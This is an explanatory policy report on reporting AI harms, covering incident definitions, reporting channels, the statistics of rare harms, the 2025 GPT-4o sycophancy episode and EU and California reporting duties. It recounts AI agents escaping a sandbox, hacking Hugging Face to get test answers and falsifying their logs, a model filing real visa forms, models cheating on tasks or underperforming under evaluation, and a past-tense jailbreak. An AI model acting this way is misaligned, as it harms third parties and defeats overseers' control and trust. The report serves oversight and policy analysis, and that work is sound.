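# Reporting harms from AI systems: mandatory, voluntary and citizen channels

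## What harm reporting is and what testing before release misses

Harm reporting means telling someone who can act that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Airlines, hospitals and carmakers have had similar reporting systems for decades. The practice is new for AI, and its terms are not yet settled.

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a pharmacist notices before anyone takes it. People disagree on whether near misses count as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions in use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only harm that happened, while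 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm" events. Laws mostly define narrower categories, such as the EU AI Act's "serious incident".

### From an event to a correction

A report is useful only as part of a sequence that runs from event to detection, report, analysis and correction. For example, a pharmacy's website chatbot tells a customer to double a dose, and the customer falls ill (the event). Somebody has to connect the illness with the chatbot (detection), but the doctor who treats the customer may never ask about it. Somebody then has to tell the pharmacy, the company that built the system or a public authority (the report). The recipient has to work out whether the model, the pharmacy's instructions to it or the customer's wording produced the advice, and whether other people got the same advice (analysis). Only then can anyone fix the cause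 (correction). Regulators call the company that built the system the provider and the pharmacy the deployer, and each sees only part of what happened.

Providers automate much of their detection. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual layers: fast filters that screen inputs and outputs, slower classifiers that re-examine flagged conversations, and periodic reviews of stored logs. These layers only cover what passes through the provider's own computers, so they miss events such as a customer's hospital admission. When an incident affects many people slightly, companies may have no way to detect it unless those people speak up.

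*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts reporting into three channels. Under mandatory reporting, the law requires specified organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. For example, California's SB 53 normally gives frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

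Voluntary reporting invites companies, employees or professionals to report under set rules but does not require them to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of NASA, which collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents on behalf of the aviation regulator. Citizen reporting comes from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which keeps a leaderboard to encourage submissions.

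Voluntary and citizen reporting are both optional, but they differ in who reports and under what rules. For example, a nurse who files a form with a professional safety scheme is a voluntary reporter, while a patient who takes the same story to a newspaper is a citizen reporter. *AI Incident Collection* (Frase, 2023) sets out trade-offs between the channels, and CSET argues for running all three together. Even when the law requires reports, some people do not file them. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with the duty to report bad reactions to vaccines.

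### What testers look for

Developers try to catch these harms before release, but they miss some. In an evaluation, they run a model on a set of prompts and score the answers. In red-teaming, people or automated attackers try to provoke the model into failing. Both usually start from someone's idea of what could go wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour afterwards. Some of the gap comes from poor measurement. Multiple-choice tests let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, and in experiments models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. But even a sound test of one quality can miss another. In one study that the review cites, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing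 conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so the benchmarks alone would not have revealed the problem.

Testers can foresee a type of failure and still miss some of its forms. For example, researchers got safety-trained models to give harmful answers by putting the requests in the past tense.

Test sessions also tend to be shorter than real ones. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Tests made up of single questions cannot detect this. There are also few testers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers often come from very different groups and places than the people AI harms most.

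After release, users find new uses for a system. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had started to bring ChatGPT deeply personal problems, a use the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

A reporting system can define the outcome to be reported, such as an injury or a financial loss, and leave the cause open. Bommasani and colleagues count this as a main benefit because regulators learn about harms they never thought to list.

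### The arithmetic of rare harms

Even if testers have thought of everything and run a large number of ordinary conversations, they can miss a harm because it is rare.

Suppose testers run *n* conversations and see no harm. If harm occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

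If testers find no harms in 30,000 conversations, the upper bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. For a service that handles 100 million conversations a week, anywhere from zero to 10,000 harms a week would be consistent with that result. The table gives the upper bound for other test sizes.

| Test conversations, none harmful | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harms a week still possible at 100 million conversations |
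|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

If a harm occurs once in a million conversations, a test of 30,000 has about a 3% chance of finding it, yet at 100 million conversations a week it happens about 100 times a week. Real tests are often much smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for models in use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that events developers never observed are likely to become prominent after release.

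The calculation makes the strong assumption that test conversations are independent random draws from the same mix that real users will produce. It also assumes that testers recognise a harm when they see one. But developers choose many test prompts because they are difficult or hostile, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes. For the failures that such prompts target, the true rate in ordinary use may be well below the bound. The bound does not apply to uses that the prompts leave out, where the true rate could be far higher.

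Developers have ways to narrow the gap. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in many thousands of tries. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, estimate that small probability for each test query, then use the ten highest values to forecast the probability for the worst query in a far larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for estimating how many people a product will hurt.

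Before release, OpenAI uses a new model to replay past conversations. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it preregistered forecasts of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would appear. The forecasts clearly beat simpler baselines on behaviours whose frequency had changed by half or more. This partly answers the objection that tests do not resemble real use. However, past conversations cannot include uses that people take up later, and Jones and colleagues' method can forecast a behaviour only after somebody has named it.

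### OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025

Testing before release can miss problems that are not rare, as one well-documented case shows. On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

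OpenAI published two explanations. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer one, from 2 May, describes the training and the tests. OpenAI trains a model by rewarding answers that score well on several measures, and for this update it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

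Offline evaluations, which run the model on stored sets of questions, "generally looked good", including those on behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The company therefore had only a few testers' unease to weigh against the good results, and it released the new version.

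In hindsight, the A/B test was a poor check for this fault. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people approve of immediately, and the test measured roughly that same immediate approval, so a more flattering model was likely to do well.

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describe a clearer warning. Three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a channel on the workplace chat service Slack to discuss the problem. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless that discussion never reached the formal review.

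Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another posted a screenshot in which the chatbot appeared to be "proud" of the user for coming off medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, citing BBC News. OpenAI said the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

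This failure was foreseeable. A researcher had identified the risk in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged the behavior. But OpenAI had not made it grounds for stopping a launch. A better test would probably have caught the problem, so the case is stronger evidence for the limits of the tests a company chooses to run than for the limits of testing itself.

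The episode is also a mixed example of citizen reporting. The complaints worked within days, and it surely helped that users could see the flattery and take screenshots of it. A job applicant whom an AI system wrongly screens out has no such evidence to post. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the correction was also only partial, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Earlier reports had less effect. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, and the more serious mental-health cases came to light later.

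### What people notice and monitors miss

Even inside a large technology company like Microsoft, people detect many of the incidents in generative AI services. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024, covering services such as the one through which businesses use OpenAI's models. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, and automated monitors caught the rest. People reported 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services.

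"People" here means both Microsoft's engineers and its customers, so the figure does not measure public complaints. The incidents are also technical failures rather than social harms. Among the severe cases that the researchers examined closely, half involved degraded performance and more than a third involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, which covers poor answers and content filters that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text.

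The reason people reported such a high share of these incidents also applies to harms. Engineers build monitors for faults they can measure; one example in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. A prompt but wrong answer doesn't set off that kind of alarm, and Chen and colleagues note that users often report these cases. Some of the gap may have closed since early 2024, because nearly half of the AI services in the study were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools for other kinds of service. But monitors that missed so many faults in the systems they covered seem unlikely to do better with harm that happens in somebody's home.

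Reports from people also took Microsoft longer to resolve than alarms from monitors, and they moved from one team to another more often. This is partly because a monitor's alarm names the failing service and often links to instructions for fixing it, while a person may only know that something is wrong.

Anthropic had this problem in spring 2026, when users of Claude Code, its programming tool, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. One contained a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. This was again a fault in a service rather than a social harm. Human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and the staff's own use of the product all missed the bug, but users noticed it. Even then, the company could not at first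 reproduce the problems or distinguish the reports from the usual complaints.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* recounts that users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. The company did not open the investigation that uncovered three bugs until late August, when the reports had become too frequent and persistent to be explained by chance.

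## Deciding which events to report

Users of Claude Code could complain about anything that bothered them, but a company with a legal duty to report needs to know which events the duty covers. The agency that receives the reports also needs no more of them than its staff can read. A reporting threshold therefore defines how severe an event must be, or what type it must be, before the company has to report it. The wording of a threshold can have odd results. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, but California officials said the event did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reports.

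### What a definition has to settle

Anyone writing a definition has to decide whether harm must already have happened. The OECD's definition requires this and the AI Incident Database's does not, so only the database would include the case of the pharmacist who catches a chatbot's dangerous dose in time. The database's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, also covers "alleged" harm. It therefore allows a case to be recorded before anyone has proved it, which suits a public archive better than a law with penalties.

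Three US agencies left harm out of their definition in October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It covers AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as running programs or sending messages in pursuit of a goal. In a "control incident", agents take significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator set on the task or the means for humans to oversee it. The actions "may or may not affect an external party". A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The term can therefore cover events much further from harm than the pharmacist's close call. By contrast, the working definition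 of misuse or malfunction incidents in NIST's *AI incident response* requires harm.

Definitions also differ in the kinds of harm they cover. The OECD lists harm to health, critical infrastructure, human rights and other legal rights, property, communities and the environment. The EU's "serious incident" follows the same outline but leaves out communities, labour rights and intellectual property. In California, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

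- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

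The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

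A severity test keeps the number of reports down. Under the EU definition, harm to health or property must be serious, and disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* introduces a draft that explains these terms to providers of high-risk AI systems. For breaches of fundamental rights, the draft limits the duty to report to significant interference on a large scale, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Recruitment software that discriminates is one example, but wrongly rejecting a single applicant would not meet that test. However, someone who sees only one rejection cannot tell whether it is part of a pattern, and the provider may not find out either unless somebody collects the individual cases.

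AI systems often cause harm by influencing someone's decision, so the definition of a reportable event has to say how direct the link to the system must be. *European Commission publishes draft guidance*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the Commission's draft accepts an indirect link. If an AI system analyses a patient's case wrongly and a clinician's use of the result leads to harm, the system's provider has to report it. This loose test brings in some cases where AI played only a small part, but a strict test would require reporters to establish the cause before filing, which is usually the job of an investigation. For a first report the loose test seems better, provided that filing does not count as an admission of fault.

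AI models can now cause harm while their developer is still testing them. The EU AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, points out that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test into real systems. SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of its models, and the US guidance covers development, evaluation and use.

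Finally, one fault can affect many people. OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update, for example, could count as one incident or as thousands. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such events among the field's open problems, and the choice has a large effect on statistics. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The two from 2024 described one case each, while the twelve from 2025 covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because some entries describe many cases at once.

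How incidents are counted can also determine whether they reach a reporting threshold. SB 53's threshold of 50 victims applies to a "single incident", so deaths from the same fault on 60 separate occasions might never meet it. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* makes a similar criticism of the EU draft, which assumes single failures by single AI systems and overlooks harm that builds up as systems interact. A workable rule is to treat one fault as one incident, however many people it affects, and to update the number of people as more come forward.

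| Definition | Must harm have happened? | Minimum severity | Link to the AI system | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD "AI incident" | Yes | None | Direct or indirect | Development counts |
| AI Incident Database | No, near harm counts | None | AI system "implicated" | No limit stated |
| EU "serious incident" | Yes | Death, serious harm or disruption, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Direct or indirect | Disputed |
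| SB 53 "critical safety incident" | Yes, except for deception | Bodily injury; for catastrophic risks, more than 50 victims or $1 billion | From "materially contribute" to "causing" | Internal use counts |
| US "control incident" | No | "Significant" actions | An agent acted without instruction | Counts |
| US "control near-miss" | No | Foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident | An agent nearly did so | Counts |

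### The Hugging Face incident under each definition

Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, it had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to a closed environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

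This incident clearly belongs in the AI Incident Database. It probably also meets the OECD's definition, which covers AI development and sets no minimum severity, although it is debatable whether an intrusion is "harm to property". It is clearly a control incident too, and would have been one as soon as the agents left the test environment, even if they had never accessed Hugging Face. But the US agencies published their guidance three months later, and it is voluntary.

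Under SB 53, only the clause on deception could apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena go through the clause's conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but in July it was unclear whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and this condition is arguably met because the test was designed to measure skill at cyberattacks. The last condition, that the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet, because a break-in with limited financial harm is far from mass casualties. It later emerged that some agents had falsified the records of their own actions, which makes deception easier to show but does little to meet the last condition.

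Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the threshold. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition, so similar events would raise the same doubts there. Arnold and Llerena object that the law puts the steps in the wrong order. Reports are supposed to start investigations, but a company can often tell whether an event points to greater danger only after somebody has investigated.

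OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Companies can also report voluntarily, and commentators differ on whether OpenAI was required to report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the incident was reportable in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article on the legal site Lawfare. Fischer and Presta (2026) call the matter unclear in *AI Goes Off Script*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

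Bastians and Herbosch begin with a flaw in the drafting. Lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a specific purpose, then reused it without adapting it when they added duties for providers of general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Read literally, the definition hardly covers the Hugging Face incident. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing on the public record points to a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves serious harm to property, which in this context seems to mean only physical objects. On this reading, OpenAI had no duty to report.

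However, the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models also count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model" as serious incidents. This evidently includes breaches caused by a model, as in this case, because one of the guidelines' examples is a model that copies out its own weights, though the phrase itself suggests an attack on a model. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also requires a report when a model's involvement leads to such a breach, even indirectly. Neither document binds a court, but Bastians and Herbosch argue that EU courts interpret a provision by its purpose as well as its wording, and that this provision exists to keep the AI Office informed of serious risks from models.

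They also have to show that the Act covered the models, since it applies to models on the EU market. The main model involved was unreleased, and OpenAI says it never intended to release it. But GPT-5.6 Sol was released publicly on 9 July, before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. Because indirect involvement is enough, Sol could trigger the duty to report, and the report would then have to cover the unreleased model too. The duty could not have been triggered this way if all the agents had run on unreleased models.

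Fischer and Presta cite the Lawfare article only for the literal reading, and they add that the Commission's guidance is not binding. Both points are correct, so the dispute is about how much weight to give the guidance and the law's purpose. Bastians and Herbosch are probably the better guide to what the Commission will do. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers. The AI Office would have had less reason to complain about the disclosure if it thought OpenAI had no duty to report. Until a court rules, though, a company can still cite the literal reading as a reason not to report.

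In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of them malicious. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Bastians and Herbosch think this may be partly because the law is unclear.

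### Harms that nobody listed

A list of reportable harms covers only what its drafters thought of. It covers more if it leaves the causes open, but SB 53 lists the causes too. If a chatbot's wrong medical advice killed 60 people, its developer would probably have nothing to report under SB 53, because the listed causes are help with a weapon, certain crimes and a model's escape from control. Mengesha and colleagues similarly argue that the EU's definition leaves out many harms that are serious by common-sense standards.

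Some harms also fall outside the usual outcomes. The people who sent Sam Altman puzzling emails about ChatGPT's revelations had no injury or loss to report, so a threshold of serious harm to health would have excluded their reports.

The US definition of a control incident avoids this difficulty because it does not list harms. It suits unexpected behaviour by agents, but it misses systems that do harm while working as their developer trained them to, such as the flattering version of ChatGPT, which broke no control. It also leaves out actions directed by an attacker, so misuse needs a separate rule.

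The most direct remedy is an open category, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, proposes in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*. Developers would have to report any incident that, in their own opinion, bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. Because the duty depends on the developer's opinion, nobody has to guess what a court would think. But a company that never looks for problems will have no opinion about them, so LawAI would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

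LawAI would use the open category to supplement a list of observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. These events would be reportable whether or not harm followed. The FRONTIER bill in the US Congress takes a similar approach. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill's definition of a critical safety incident has four triggers, three of which require no harm.

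Arnold and Llerena would choose events by how much they are likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks. Their candidates include unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology, and failures of safety measures. The word "unexpected" is useful in a reporting rule because it covers events that could not be listed in advance. However, two companies could disagree in good faith about what they had expected, so a rule that relied on this word alone would be hard to enforce.

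### Near misses and the ratio of 300 to 1

Near-miss reports can reveal a danger before anyone is harmed. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries collect them routinely, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Bastians and Herbosch would include a near miss when it indicates a material increase in the systemic risk from a model.

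An episode at Anthropic illustrates the kind of event such rules would cover. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the company was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

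The OECD and EU definitions require harm, and the episode apparently caused none. SB 53 does not seem to cover it either. It looks like a control incident if filing the forms counts as a "significant" action, which is debatable. Yet it showed that a model could respond to a broken test by acting on a live government website, which is worth knowing before a model does the same with a payment or a prescription. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

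Advocates of near-miss reporting often quote a ratio of 300 near misses to one serious injury. The ratio comes from *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) by Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company. Heinrich estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury (a fall without a bruise, for example), 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Later editions specified that the ratio applied to similar accidents involving the same person, but people who quote it today usually drop that condition.

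Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, reviewed the evidence for Heinrich's estimate in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). The records behind the estimate are no longer available, so nobody can check how Heinrich arrived at it. Manuele also rejected many managers' conclusion that reducing minor accidents will reduce serious ones in proportion, because serious injuries often have different causes.

There is even less reason to expect a fixed ratio of near misses to serious harms for AI. A single model update can change the number of near misses overnight, and how often chatbots recommend wrong doses is a poor guide to how often AI agents will break into companies' systems. Near-miss reporting is useful even without a fixed ratio, because some near misses share a cause with a serious harm, and fixing that cause prevents both. This is a reason to select near misses by how bad the outcome could have been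 rather than collect as many as possible.

### The risk of too many reports

Open categories and near-miss rules could bring in more reports than anybody can read. For example, if one in 100,000 conversations with a consumer chatbot contained a dangerous answer that the user noticed in time, a service with 100 million conversations a week would produce 1,000 near misses a week.

There are few frontier developers, but their agents misbehave often. Arnold and Llerena cite the evaluation group METR, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses frequently. If developers had to report each attempt separately, the important reports would be hard to spot.

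Arnold and Llerena respond that the effort of reporting should match the event. A law can cover many kinds of events if the reports are short, and require longer disclosures for a narrower group. Many events could also go into periodic reports, where companies could combine and anonymise them. A developer might then report an escape into outside systems at once and list blocked attempts every few months. This largely meets the objection for frontier developers, but a bare total would hide the unusual events that an open category is meant to catch, so the periodic report would need room for a few descriptions.

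The scheme also depends on companies grading events in the same way. NIST, NSA and CISA advise each organisation to establish its own severity scores, and they list incident severity scores as an area for future work. Without a shared scale, one company may report an event immediately while another includes the same kind of event in a quarterly list.

The objection is stronger for consumer products. A company could reasonably send counts and a sample of near misses, and file individual reports only for actual harm and for anything it cannot explain.

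### Revising the definition

Lawmakers can also correct a definition after seeing which events it misses. SB 53 provides for a yearly review, starting by January 2027, of the terms that decide which models and developers the law covers. The review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so changing that definition takes new legislation. LawAI proposes letting the state's Office of Emergency Services add categories of incident by regulation.

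LawAI would also extend the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. SB 53 currently requires reports only about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Public data do not show whether the main model in the Hugging Face incident exceeded that threshold. As training becomes more efficient, very capable models can fall below it.

California has started to respond with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which refers to AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. According to LawAI, the order calls for an updated definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the one at Hugging Face. In November, the governor's office announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

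Each revision makes it harder to compare one year's reports with the last, and companies have to relearn the rule. More seriously, officials can revise a definition only in response to events they have heard about. The Hugging Face break-in became public because the victim noticed it and disclosed it five days before OpenAI did. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed, so regular revision cannot replace an open category that obliges the developer to report.

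## Requiring AI companies to report

A definition of a reportable event has no effect until a law specifies who must report, to which body, by when, and the penalty for not reporting. The EU and California already have such laws for AI companies, and New York and Illinois will have them from the start of 2027. Under all of these laws, the company involved decides whether an event counts. In 2026, several events involving OpenAI's agents gave regulators a chance to see how this works in practice.

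The EU, China and California all require reports of AI incidents, though the claim that only the EU does has persisted into 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted two jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, the EU and China. California's requirement came later, in SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025.

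The table compares the two European duties with California's.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers |
| To whom | The market surveillance authority of each country where the incident occurred | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority |
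| What starts the clock | The provider or, "where applicable", the deployer learns of the incident | The provider knows or reasonably suspects that its model led to the harm | The developer discovers the incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
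| Follow-up | Investigation, risk assessment and corrective action | Updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | An amended report, if the developer wishes |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | The same | Exempt from the public records law; yearly anonymised summary |
| Maximum penalty | None in Article 73 itself | 3% of yearly sales | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

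### Europe's two duties

The AI Act treats AI systems with a specific high-risk use, such as software that ranks job applicants, separately from the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system led to the incident, or that such a link is reasonably likely. The 15, 10 and 2 days in the table are outer limits, so a provider that confirms the link on the third day cannot wait until the fifteenth. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. A provider that lacks some of the facts may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

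The wording leaves some doubt about when the outer limit starts. Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack too far down the queue, and the caller dies. The ambulance service, which is the deployer, connects the death with the ranking on 10 March but does not tell the provider until 16 March. If the ambulance service's knowledge starts the 10-day limit, the report is due on 20 March and the provider has four days left. If only the provider's knowledge matters, the report is due on 26 March. Providers can protect themselves with contracts that require customers to tell them about such events within a day or so.

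After reporting, the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could hide the cause. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not it has acted. This helps with detecting rare faults, because a fault that injures one person in each of six countries looks like six separate accidents until someone combines the reports.

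Providers may not have to comply with Article 73 yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers have since postponed at least part of the Act's high-risk regime. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for a related duty, which requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. The delay probably extends to Article 73 in practice, since the article applies only to high-risk systems, but providers should check this before relying on it.

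The guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission produced a draft in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, but its announcement still offers only the draft. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the reporting duty should give authorities early warning of harmful patterns and make providers clearly accountable.

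The reporting duty for general-purpose models is already in force. It applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 55 requires their providers to track and document serious incidents and possible remedies, and to report what is relevant "without undue delay". Article 55 does not set a deadline in days, but the Code of Practice does, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines. The Code is voluntary, though the Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance. A provider that has not signed the Code must still report, but can dispute how soon it has to do so.

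The Code calls for much more follow-up than California does. If a provider takes six months to resolve a serious cybersecurity breach, it must send the AI Office a first report within five days, then about six updates and a final report. A provider can cover several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. It must also keep its records for at least five years.

The Commission's reporting template says filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Whether that will hold in practice "remains to be seen", act legal writes, but it notes that EU data protection law works similarly and that companies that report a data breach do not automatically face sanctions.

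### California, New York and Illinois

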